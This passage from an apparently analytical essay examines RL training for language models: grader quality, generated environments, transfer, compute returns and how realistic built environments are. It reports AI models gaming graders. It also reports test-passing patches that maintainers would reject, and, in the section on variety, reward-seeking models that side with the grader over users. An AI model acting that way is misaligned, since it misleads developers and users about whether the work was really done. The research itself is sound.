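Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. This figure allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. Some of the rejected AI patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code or did not fix the reported bug.

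The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. Still, a training grader based only on these tests would have rewarded a lot of work that the project did not want.

In the same METR study, the tests seemed to reject few valid patches. Maintainers examined failed patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. OpenAI found overly strict tests far more often, perhaps because it audited only tasks that a strong model still struggled with. METR's sample included patches from weaker models, which fail more of the tasks whose tests are sound.

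FrontierCode tries to grade by the maintainers' standard. In one task, the model has to write a new function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program behaves correctly today, but the lines could end up in different places if the function later changes. FrontierCode fails this solution, which an ordinary test of the program's output would pass.

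Building graders of this kind took a lot of human work. More than 20 maintainers worked on the first version's 150 tasks, and each task took over 40 hours, or at least 6,000 hours in total. Besides the alternative solution and the attempts to cheat, each author wrote four solutions of varying quality to check that the grader ranked them sensibly. An experienced lead and a Cognition researcher then reviewed every task, and researchers also tried solving some tasks and succeeded. According to Lu and colleagues, FrontierCode's graders accept wrong solutions at a rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

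The second version needed even closer checking. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the reference solution differs from the fix the project adopted in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version. More rigorous human and automated reviews often revealed subtle flaws in the adopted fixes, including a security hole that an AI agent found. A pipeline that collects fixes from GitHub and treats them as correct would copy such flaws into its reference solutions. It would also miss some of what maintainers expect. In FrontierCode 2.0, for example, the model is expected to fix a bug everywhere it occurs, even if the prompt mentions only one place. When FrontierCode 2.0 launched in October, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

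### Will checking remain human work?

The case that compute replaces human labor as the limit is strongest where a program can test the result. Agents can already run reference solutions, attack graders and repair some of them for less than a dollar per task. DeepSeek's inspection and repair agents do this at scale. OpenAI also thinks evaluation faults have recently become easier to find, because better models can inspect more of the material. As models improve, more of this checking should require compute rather than human labor. Training can also tolerate some faulty tasks, as long as the model can't learn to exploit the faults, so a lab doesn't have to meet FrontierCode's standard on every task. A benchmark has more reason to meet it, because a few faulty tasks can distort a comparison between two models with similar performance.

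The opposite conclusion is more convincing where success depends on somebody's judgment. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems cannot evaluate success on tasks they do not yet understand, and that the missing signal has to come from voters, customers and other people outside the lab. This is too strong for tasks checked by a compiler or a physics simulator, which returns the same result however little the model understands. It fits work like Epoch AI's much better. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that evaluating models on their colleagues' real tasks took more work than most standard benchmarks. After its two audits, OpenAI called for new benchmarks built by experienced software developers.

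Labs can reduce the human share of the work by having people check only some tasks. If people find ten faulty tasks in a random sample of 100, the true rate for the whole batch is probably between about 5% and 18%, whether the batch has 1,000 tasks or a million. The lab can use that estimate to decide whether to trust the pipeline, but it still won't know which of the unchecked tasks are faulty. Checking tasks that seem doubtful can help more than checking a random sample. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model learned from its own majority vote instead of an answer key. Supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they picked them at random.

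When people check only a sample of tasks, their workload depends mainly on how long the tasks are and how many kinds there are. Suppose the invented lab with 100 engineers has people blind-solve 500 tasks a year, spread over all its fields and pipelines. At 27 hours each, this takes 13,500 hours, or 7% of the engineers' time. If the tasks become ten times as long, checking 500 takes 68%, even if the lab generates no more tasks.

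## Do more generated environments keep improving models?

A task can pass every check and still waste compute if the model learns nothing new from it. A lab that can generate thousands of valid tasks therefore needs to know how much the next batch will improve the model.

The lab can give a model more to train on in three ways:

- run more attempts at the same tasks, such as another 64 rollouts on the 29 February bug
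- add tasks in the same environment, for example by breaking the calendar program in a hundred other places
- add environments with their own rules and tools, such as a spreadsheet program or a web shop

Extra attempts take only compute. Automated construction makes new tasks and new environments cheap as well, but they don't seem to be equally useful.

### More tasks or more environments?

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments that can each produce unlimited tasks. In the sorting environment, for example, a program generates a list of numbers, the model has to sort it without running any code, and the grader compares the answer with the output of a sorting program. Other environments cover multiplication, Sudoku, integrals and puzzles from programming contests. To keep the problems difficult as the model improves, each environment adds a harder level once the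 model gets 90% of its attempts right at the hardest level so far.

Researchers trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. Each collection contained all the smaller ones. They tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments, and all four did better with every larger collection. The smallest collection contained only multiplication, which can supply endless new problems, so a shortage of problems can't explain why it gave the worst results.

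Some of the test environments resemble the training ones, though. For instance, the collection of 256 includes CountdownEqual, and the test includes CountdownClose. A larger collection is more likely to contain an environment similar to one in the test, which could account for part of the improvement.

Results on outside benchmarks make it less likely that this explains everything. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained for more than 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems and had stopped improving. Another 3,600 GPU hours on the same problems raised its average score on six math, coding and logic benchmarks by 0.49 points. About 1,100 GPU hours on the 400 new environments raised it by 3.37 points, more than 20 times as much per hour. Variety may not account for the whole gain, because the new problems also got harder as the model improved. In a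 separate test with 256 environments, adjusting the difficulty this way worked better than drawing problems from a fixed range.

People wrote all 400 environments. The team tried using leading language models to write them, but found that without human help it was hard to get clear prompts, reliable problem generators and graders that could handle unexpected answers. So these experiments are evidence that variety helps, but not that AI systems can supply it.

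Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, used AI-written problems to test the effect of variety. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on real programming-contest problems. Its performance leveled off early, and increasing the number of problems from 25,000 to 81,000 helped little.

The next experiment used 20,000 generated problems, either all in one environment or 5,000 in each of four. In that one environment, the model writes a program that matches examples of inputs and outputs. In the other three, it predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or finds an input that makes a program fail a test.

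Spreading the problems over four environments clearly improved the model's results on math problems, although all the training was on code. On coding problems, the model did slightly worse with one attempt per problem but better with ten. Training on the four-environment set also gave better results than training on the 25,000 real problems, both on math and on coding with ten attempts, and a second 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. The comparison with real problems doesn't isolate the effect of variety, since the generated ones may also differ in difficulty and style. The comparison between the two generated sets isolates it better, but the variety was modest because all four environments use short Python functions.

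### How far does practice carry over?

New environments would matter less if skills learned in one carried over fully to others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this transfer by training models in one environment at a time and testing them in all five. The environments were a web shop, a search tool for answering questions, a household simulator, a crafting game and a grid world. The table averages the results over the five choices of training environment.

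| Model size | Gain where the model trained | Gain in the other four environments | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 50.7 points | 3.3 points | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 41.5 points | 3.4 points | 8% |

Practice carried over much better between tasks in the same environment. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on the easier web-shop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A model that has learned how an environment works may therefore gain little from more tasks there. This would help explain why Zeng and colleagues' models learned less from endless multiplication problems than from a mixture.

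Across both models, training in one environment raised scores in another in 28 of 40 cases. Training seems to transfer better when the environments make similar demands. Practice with the search tool raised the larger model's web-shop score by 18 points, because both environments reward precise queries. The worst result came from training in the grid world, which lowered the same model's web-shop score from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues think the model had learned to rely on the list of available actions that the grid world provides at every step. That can't fully explain the drop, because the same training raised the smaller model's web-shop score from 15.30 to 28.36.

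Models usually kept what they had learned when they trained in another environment. For example, after the larger model had trained on the web shop, training on the crafting game lowered its web-shop score only from 86.50 to 86.32. A lab can therefore add environments without losing much of the earlier benefit, but it may need one for almost every kind of work it cares about.

These results are closer to Patel's view of transfer than to Greenblatt's. But they come from a small model that had practiced in one environment, while Greenblatt was talking about a much stronger model that had practiced learning on the job in very many environments.

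### What does each further environment add?

Xu and colleagues, whose pipeline imitates online tools, trained models on 50, 75 and all 85 of their generated environments and tested how well the models used tools in multi-turn conversations. Scores rose with each increase for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, but going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, which Xu and colleagues describe as diminishing returns.

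The first step added 25 environments, however, and the second only ten. If every environment helped equally, the second gain would be 40% of the first. If instead each doubling of the number of environments added the same amount, it would be

$$\frac{\ln(85/75)}{\ln(75/50)} \approx 31\%.$$

We should therefore expect a smaller second gain even without diminishing returns. The gain per environment fell only if the second gain was less than 40% of the first, and it fell faster than the doubling rule implies only if the second gain was less than 31% of the first. The larger sets presumably also contained more training conversations, since there are about 30 per environment, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of adding environments from the effect of adding tasks.

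Over the whole collection, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on this test rose from 33.5 to 48.5, or about 0.18 points per environment. Xu and colleagues also compared their models with models other teams had trained on larger generated collections. The table shows the change in average score across four benchmarks.

| Collection | Environments | Training tasks | Gain, 4-billion model | Gain per 100 environments, 4-billion model | Gain, 8-billion model |
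|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvFactory (Xu and colleagues) | 85 | 2,575 | +6.7 | 7.9 | +4.2 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | +5.5 | 2.9 | +3.5 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | +1.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The largest collection helped least, and the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse after training on it. But the teams used different training methods, and Xu and colleagues were comparing their own system with its rivals. About half of their 4-billion-parameter model's gain came from imitating worked examples before RL began. Still, the number of environments alone is a poor predictor of how much a collection will improve a model.

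If the doubling rule held, cheaper construction would help a lot at first and then less and less. Cutting the cost per environment by 99% would let a lab build 100 times as many for the same money, which is about 6.6 doublings. Getting the same benefit again would require another hundredfold increase in the number of environments.

These numbers may not hold for leading labs' models. The models that trained on different numbers of environments had at most 8 billion parameters, and some of their gains came from skills that leading models already have, such as multiplication. Larger models may be better at applying skills to new tasks, or may have already learned most of what a simple environment can teach.

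DeepSeek and *Agent-World* describe larger collections, with more than 1,800 environments each. The gains that DeepSeek credits to synthetic data and environments suggest that the approach works for stronger models, but we can't infer from them how much another thousand environments would have added.

### Why generated environments repeat themselves

Xu and colleagues suspect that their later environments overlapped with earlier ones in how the tools worked or how the tasks were structured. For instance, a hotel-booking tool and a car-rental tool may use different words but both require searching a list, finding an ID and passing it to a booking function.

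Some repetition is a matter of chance. Suppose a language model has $K$ equally likely ideas for an environment, and a lab asks it for an idea $n$ times without mentioning the earlier answers. The expected number of different ideas is

$$K\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^n\right).$$

With 200 equally likely ideas, 100 requests produce about 79 different ones, 400 produce about 173, and 800 produce about 196. So the last 400 requests add only about 23 new ideas. A real model produces some ideas much more often than others, so repeats start sooner.

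Filters can narrow a collection further, because a pipeline that keeps only tasks a program can check will discard the same kinds of work each time. Filters can also leave too many easy tasks. In one set of about 25,000 problems that Sancaktar and colleagues generated, 40% had a pass rate of at least 85%, and only 9% had a pass rate between 10% and 26%. When they trained a model only on generated problems, without controlling the mix of difficulty, it improved mainly on easy coding tests and got worse on medium ones.

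One remedy is to start each problem from different material. Sancaktar and colleagues gave the AI system 25 to 50 random lines of open-source code and asked it to build a problem around the code's logic. Adding these problems to the real ones improved coding results more than adding variations on the real ones did. The variety came from code that programmers had written for other purposes, so the method still relies on past human work, but it needs no new human labor for each problem.

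### Measuring variety

The number of environments, tools or fields doesn't show how evenly tasks are spread among them. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data had four types of agent task, but 59% of the tasks were web search and 29% were software repair. Ecologists adjust for this kind of unevenness by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares. By this measure, the mix was only as varied as one with 2.3 equally common types.

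A lab can also have a program compare the wording of tasks. This catches paraphrases but would probably treat hotel booking and car rental as different. Comparing the structure of environments better reflects the skills they require. Xi and colleagues, for example, list whether an environment shows the available actions, gives rewards along the way and requires knowledge of the world.

The most direct measure is transfer, or how much practice in one environment helps in another. If it helps almost as much as practice in the second environment itself, a lab has little reason to pay for both. In Xi and colleagues' results, practice with the search tool improved the larger model's web-shop performance 32% as much as practice in the web shop did. The figure was only 14% for transfer from the web shop to the search tool, so transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. The drawback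 is that testing every environment in a collection this way takes a separate training run for each one.

### Aiming at the learner's weak points

A lab can avoid some repetition by looking at what its model gets wrong. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI system to do this by reshaping existing tasks. The system reviews the agent's attempts, identifies a weakness and writes a layer of code around the environment. This layer can change the starting state, the information the agent sees or the actions it may take, but the original grader stays in place. New attempts then show whether the changed version is solvable and still challenging.

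If an agent submits repairs without testing them, the layer can block its submissions until it has run the tests. In the calendar task, the agent would have to run the date tests before submitting its fix.

In the main experiments, the system turns the agent's attempts into short pieces of written advice that the agent can use on later tasks, without changing the model's weights. In the testing example, the advice is to run the relevant tests before and after each change. Huang and colleagues compared three sources of practice on SWE-bench Verified, each with 300 environments and 15 pieces of advice.

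| Source of practice | Success rate | Gain over no advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.67% | – |
| Tasks from the generator SWE-smith | 50.37% | 2.70 points |
| Existing tasks, unchanged | 52.13% | 4.46 points |
| Existing tasks, reshaped around the agent's weaknesses | 54.79% | 7.12 points |

Gains from the generated tasks and from the unchanged tasks flattened out, while the reshaped tasks were still helping at 300 tasks. The system built each new batch of 50 reshaped tasks for the agent as already trained on the previous batches, whereas the other two sources did not adjust to what the agent had learned.

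The 2.7-point lead over unchanged tasks is about as large as the standard deviation between repeated runs in the main experiment on this benchmark. But reshaped tasks did better with all four models tested, by 2.7 to 3.7 points, so it is more certain that they are better than by how much.

The comparison holds the number of environments equal across sources, but not the compute. The reshaped tasks need extra attempts for the diagnosis and for testing each new version. The diagnosis uses compute to find out what the agent can't do yet, which a person might otherwise do. People still supplied the original tasks and graders, and tasks from a generator gave the smallest gain.

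A smaller experiment did train the weights, using RL on an 8-billion-parameter model. In the household simulator, training on reshaped environments instead of the originals raised the success rate on familiar types of task from 81.4% to 87.9%. On unfamiliar types, the rate was 89.6% with the originals and 88.8% with the reshaped environments. In a web shop, reshaping raised the success rate from 66.0% to 67.4%. So targeting can help RL too, though it didn't improve results on the unfamiliar tasks here.

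### Can variety encourage reward-seeking?

Variety may also encourage reward-seeking, a habit developers don't want, in which a model chooses its actions by reasoning about what will earn a high score. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. For example, a reward-seeking model might decide not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice. This isn't reward hacking, since the model does what the developer intended, but it does so for the wrong reason.

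Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during RL. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

For example, suppose a lab has enough compute for 10,000 rollouts. If it runs them all in one environment, RL has up to 10,000 chances to reinforce a habit that works only there. If it spreads them evenly over 100 environments, RL has only 100 chances to reinforce each such habit, but still has up to 10,000 to reinforce a strategy that works in all of them. Testing a repair before submitting it is one such strategy, and working out what the grader rewards is another. The mechanism that makes variety useful could therefore also make reward-seeking more common.

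*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough. The variety needed grows roughly as a power law of that initial rarity.

Tests on real models have so far looked at the amount of RL, not its variety. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that somebody else, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by the LessWrong user vigji, tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't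 refute the o3 result, but it suggests that RL doesn't always have this effect.

If the prediction about variety is right, flaws that differ from one generated grader to the next may still be more harmful than random noise, because a reward-seeking model could look for the flaw in each task.

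## What does additional RL compute buy?

If labor no longer limited the supply of environments, a lab's progress would depend on how much skill its models gain from additional compute. The forecast's third claim is that each doubling of RL compute adds about the same amount of skill. In the largest public experiments, which used a fixed set of problems, the returns from each doubling shrank quickly once a model had made half of its possible gain.

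### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on RL runs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model solving math problems. Tests of individual design choices took between 3,500 and 16,000 GPU-hours each, and the longest run took 100,000. Every 100 training steps, the team measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 problems that it had held out from training. After an early phase, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

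$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours. $A$ is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never exceeds. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. $B$ is the steepness. When it is higher, the model needs less extra compute to get from the midpoint to near the ceiling.

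The team fitted this curve to the first half of the 100,000-hour run. It closely matched the second half and gave a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% from the same data, so a lab that relied on it would have expected far larger gains from additional compute.

To see how returns shrink, take the standard run, which had a ceiling of 61%, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.92. Rearranging the formula gives the compute needed for any share $f$ of the possible gain:

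$$C = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/B}$$

The model needs roughly 8,000 GPU-hours to reach 90% of the gain, since $f/(1-f)$ is 9 and $9^{1/1.92}$ is about 3.14. It needs about 27,800 to reach 99%. If the model started at a pass rate of 30%, the 5,400 GPU-hours after the midpoint would raise its pass rate from 45.5% to 57.9%, and the next 20,000 would add less than three percentage points.

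The first doubling of compute after the midpoint adds 29% of the possible gain, the second 14% and the third 5%. Returns per doubling are therefore roughly steady only in the middle of the curve.

### What raises the ceiling?

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | GPU-hours for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 | 8,000 |
| Longer attempts | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 | 36,000 |
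| Larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 | 40,000 |
| Larger model | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 | 16,000 |

Increasing the limit on each attempt from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens raised the model's performance ceiling but more than quadrupled the compute needed to get halfway to it. Learning from more attempts in each update had a similar effect. Using a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, raised the ceiling most. It overtook the small model with a sixth of the RL compute, though its pretraining presumably took much more compute.

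Some changes to the training method also raised the ceiling. With an early version of the method, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A different formula for the updates also helped, as did dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. A streaming setup that keeps chips from sitting idle mainly helped the model approach the ceiling faster. It made little difference how advantages were scaled, or whether each batch had fewer problems with more attempts at each.

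The two kinds of change are hard to separate. When Khatri and colleagues removed any one of these choices from their final method, the ceiling changed by at most about two points, their margin of error, and the main loss was in speed. The improvements seem to overlap, so once most are in place, no single one matters much.

### Do new tasks raise it?

Each ceiling is specific to one model and one set of problems. Additional compute in these runs meant more passes over the same roughly 52,000 problems. One pass took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so the standard run had gone through the set about five times when it reached 90% of its gain. The run may have leveled off because an 8-billion-parameter model can't do much better, or because the model had little left to learn from those problems. Generating more problems would help only in the second case.

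If new tasks do raise the ceiling, they can substitute for a lot of compute. In the example above, doubling the compute from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours adds about 2.2 points. New tasks that raised the ceiling by 2.5 points would add as much with no extra compute, if the midpoint and steepness stayed the same. For a model that has made 99% of its gain, raising the ceiling by a quarter of a point would match another doubling. So new tasks become more valuable relative to compute as a lab nears the ceiling on its existing tasks.

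In the one direct test of adding a different kind of task, Khatri and colleagues trained a model on math and code together. Its math ceiling was 59.5%, compared with 61% for math alone, a difference within the margin of error. The model also improved at code, which had a separate ceiling of 61.5%. Going from half to 90% of the gain in code took 7.5 times the compute, compared with about three times for math. New environments might therefore add new skills to improve without raising the ceiling on old ones. A lab with thousands of environments could then keep making progress for a long time, although progress in each one soon levels off.

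Two experiments described earlier are consistent with this. New environments helped Zeng and colleagues' model after it had stopped improving on its old problems, while Sancaktar and colleagues gained little from more problems of the same kind. Neither team estimated where performance would level off, so the new environments may only have helped the model reach sooner a level it would have reached anyway. A lab could settle this by training copies of one model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments until each leveled off.

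This evidence applies even less directly to long agent tasks, such as a day's work in a code repository. Khatri and colleagues leave those tasks to future work, along with any formula that includes the amount of training data.

### Bits per token

In an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much a model can learn from each token. In pretraining, the next token carries at most about 16 bits of information, and around 3 bits once the model predicts text well. A pass/fail score carries at most one bit per rollout, so longer rollouts yield less information per token, as the table shows.

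| Type of training | Most information per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 3,000,000 bits |
| RL with 10,000-token rollouts | 100 bits |
| RL with 500,000-token rollouts, as Mechanize forecast | 2 bits |
| RL with million-token rollouts | 1 bit |

At Mechanize's estimate of $7.50 per rollout, a lab pays at least $7.50 for each bit. Longer tasks raise that cost. When Ord wrote, the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every seven months, and Kinniment and colleagues now find a doubling time of 3.6 months. If rollouts grow in proportion, the information per token halves each time task length doubles.

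Ord notes that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than the limit in either kind of training. Graders that give partial credit can convey more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a repair worked is nearly always useful and knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly ever is. A commenter on one of Ord's later essays similarly argued that RL could have supplied only a tiny fraction of the information in o3, but made an obvious difference to what the model can do.

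Ord thinks RL has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. Pretraining covers everything people have written about, so an improvement on one benchmark used to come with improvements on many untested topics. He expects less of this broad improvement from RL. If he is right, extra compute improves skills mostly where the lab has environments, which makes the supply of environments more important. Consistent with this, Xi and colleagues' small agents carried over only 7–8% of their gains to other environments.

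### How much did o1 and o3 gain?

OpenAI has published a few charts of performance against RL compute, but most of the numbers are missing from the axes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord reconstructed the scale. The charts show scores on AIME, a high-school math competition. For o1, 100 times as much RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much inference compute, which let the model think for longer, raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the RL rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart that extends to o3 supports this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

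That is about 4.7 points per doubling over more than 13 doublings, which looks like the steady return that the forecast requires. In Khatri and colleagues' standard run, by contrast, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only 4.2 times the compute, and little gain is left after that. The two results can't be compared directly because the benchmarks and models differ. But if OpenAI kept adding tasks and improving its methods as it scaled up, its long, slow climb could consist of many short curves like the one in Khatri and colleagues' run, and the steady return would have come from compute and new tasks together.

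Ord thinks that the climb was affordable only because RL started so small. If a lab's RL compute is a fraction $r$ of its pretraining compute, increasing RL tenfold multiplies total training compute by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}.$$

Increasing RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises total training compute by 9%. Going from 10% to 100% raises the total by 82%, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL compute had reached the level of its pretraining compute by July 2025. Ord expected other labs to get perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase in RL compute before further scaling became expensive.

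He calculates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This figure is much less secure than his reading of the charts. He starts from two estimates that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute, then doubles the orders of magnitude from three to six to convert inference compute to RL compute. If RL needed only 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as inference, the increase would be about 32,000-fold.

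### Replies to Ord

A commenter on the forum copy, *How well does RL scale*, objected that RL and inference are not interchangeable, because extra thinking time stops helping at some point and RL raises the level at which that happens. The commenter argued that an old model with unlimited time still wouldn't match a new one. Ord agreed that RL makes longer thinking useful and that this was most of its benefit, but he replied that users have to pay for the longer thinking every time, whereas a lab pays for training once. The commenter expected users to pay, because models that can do longer tasks are worth more, and thought that the next thousandfold increase in RL would help at least as much as the last one.

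Another commenter found a gap in the link between Ord's two essays. If RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to convey the same information, the whole curve moves to the right on a logarithmic axis but doesn't get flatter. It would be flatter only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

Ord accepted this and suggested that longer attempts might be part of the reason. While DeepSeek trained R1, the length of the model's attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps $n$. Total compute then grows as $n^2$, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If skill rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the growth in length alone halves the gain from each doubling of compute. The commenter noted that a lab could limit this effect by controlling the length of attempts.

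The same commenter thought that models might also be overfitting their training tasks. While RL budgets were small, adding compute was cheaper than adding data. As compute becomes the larger expense, labs have more reason to spend on new and better tasks, which should make the curve steeper again. Building tasks cheaply and automatically would presumably speed up this shift. The commenter guessed that scaling RL would still be worse than scaling pretraining, but by much less than Ord estimated.

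A third reply was that labs may not divide their compute according to efficiency. Some skills can't be learned from existing text, so a lab may put most of its compute into RL even if pretraining gives better returns on everything else.

### What drove progress in 2026?

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that this loss doesn't depend on RL. Comparing models with the same loss but different capabilities therefore gives a rough idea of the effect of training after pretraining. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, gives figures for OpenAI's models.

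| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher on Epoch AI's index. That gives a rough estimate of at most about two points per doubling of RL compute. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At two points per doubling, a lab would need well over 100 times as much RL compute every year to match that pace without other improvements. Anthropic's fourfold annual growth in compute spending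 would buy about four points a year, or somewhat more if chips get cheaper. Even this estimate probably overstates the effect of compute, since OpenAI's tasks and methods presumably also improved between o1 and o3.

Most of the progress must then have come from something else. According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this total includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply there points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

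Ord estimated that pretraining a reasoning model took about $10^{25}$ operations. A model with that much pretraining could have used at most nine times as much compute for RL and stayed under the limit. So the enormous increases in RL compute that he thought would soon be necessary can't explain the improvement in most of these Claude models.

Pretraining progress has also recovered, though Ord assumed it had stalled. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Growth in capability scores hasn't sped up nearly as much, but some of the recent gains probably came from better base models. Better base models may also raise the ceiling for RL, as the larger model did for Khatri and colleagues.

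Environments still matter. Better tasks and graders count as "algorithmic progress" if the term covers everything that improves a model without more training compute. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and Kaplan warns that intensive training can amplify a flaw in the rewards of even one. More compute can therefore make a model worse if the lab doesn't check its environments well.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs also need it for experiments and for generating data. Its contribution is hard to separate from that of algorithms. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Khatri and colleagues saw this with batch size. Small batches looked better early in training, and large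 ones overtook them only after the team had used much more compute.

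## How realistic can a built environment be?

RL compute makes a model better at the tasks in a lab's environments, but the lab wants it to be good at real work. The realism gap is the performance a model loses when it moves from the built environment it trained in to the real situation.

Researchers measure how realistic a built environment is in two ways. They can give one agent similar tasks in the built environment and the real one and compare its scores, which shows whether the built one is easier. They can also train a model in the built environment and test it in the real one, which shows whether the training was useful. Training can be useful even when the agent's scores in the two environments differ widely.

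### Copied websites

*WebHarbor* (2026) copied 153 real websites, including working logins, bookings and purchases, which took 57 volunteers and their coding agents five months. Four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on the copies of 15 popular sites than on the live versions, though the agents ranked in the same order on both. Some of that difference comes from obstacles on the live web. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one live benchmark, and 22% of the tasks in another were out of date.

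The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with RL on the copies alone. They compared it with a model trained from the same checkpoint with the same RL method on 704 live sites. The table shows success rates in percent. WebArena is a set of test sites that other researchers built.

| Model | WebVoyager (live sites) | Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 60.2 | 47.0 | 26.1 |
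| After RL on live sites | 74.1 | 67.0 | 20.4 |
| After RL on copies | 81.2 | 70.4 | 28.8 |

The model trained on the copies did better than the one trained on the live web, even on live sites it had never seen in any form. This is probably because a model can log in, change settings and place orders on a copy, which is hard to allow on a real site. On WebArena, the copy-trained model's biggest lead was 21.4 points, on transactions.

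The live results for the other two models come from an earlier project, and the sites may have changed since. The scores also leave out attempts that failed for reasons such as a bot check, which an agent working for a real user would have to handle. The team trained only one small model.

People did much of the work that made the copies faithful. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 copies had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions. The coding agents often missed these faults. Human reviewers checked each site two or three times, for one to two hours each time. With about 23 tasks per site, that is 5 to 16 minutes of review per task, plus the time volunteers spent guiding the agents.

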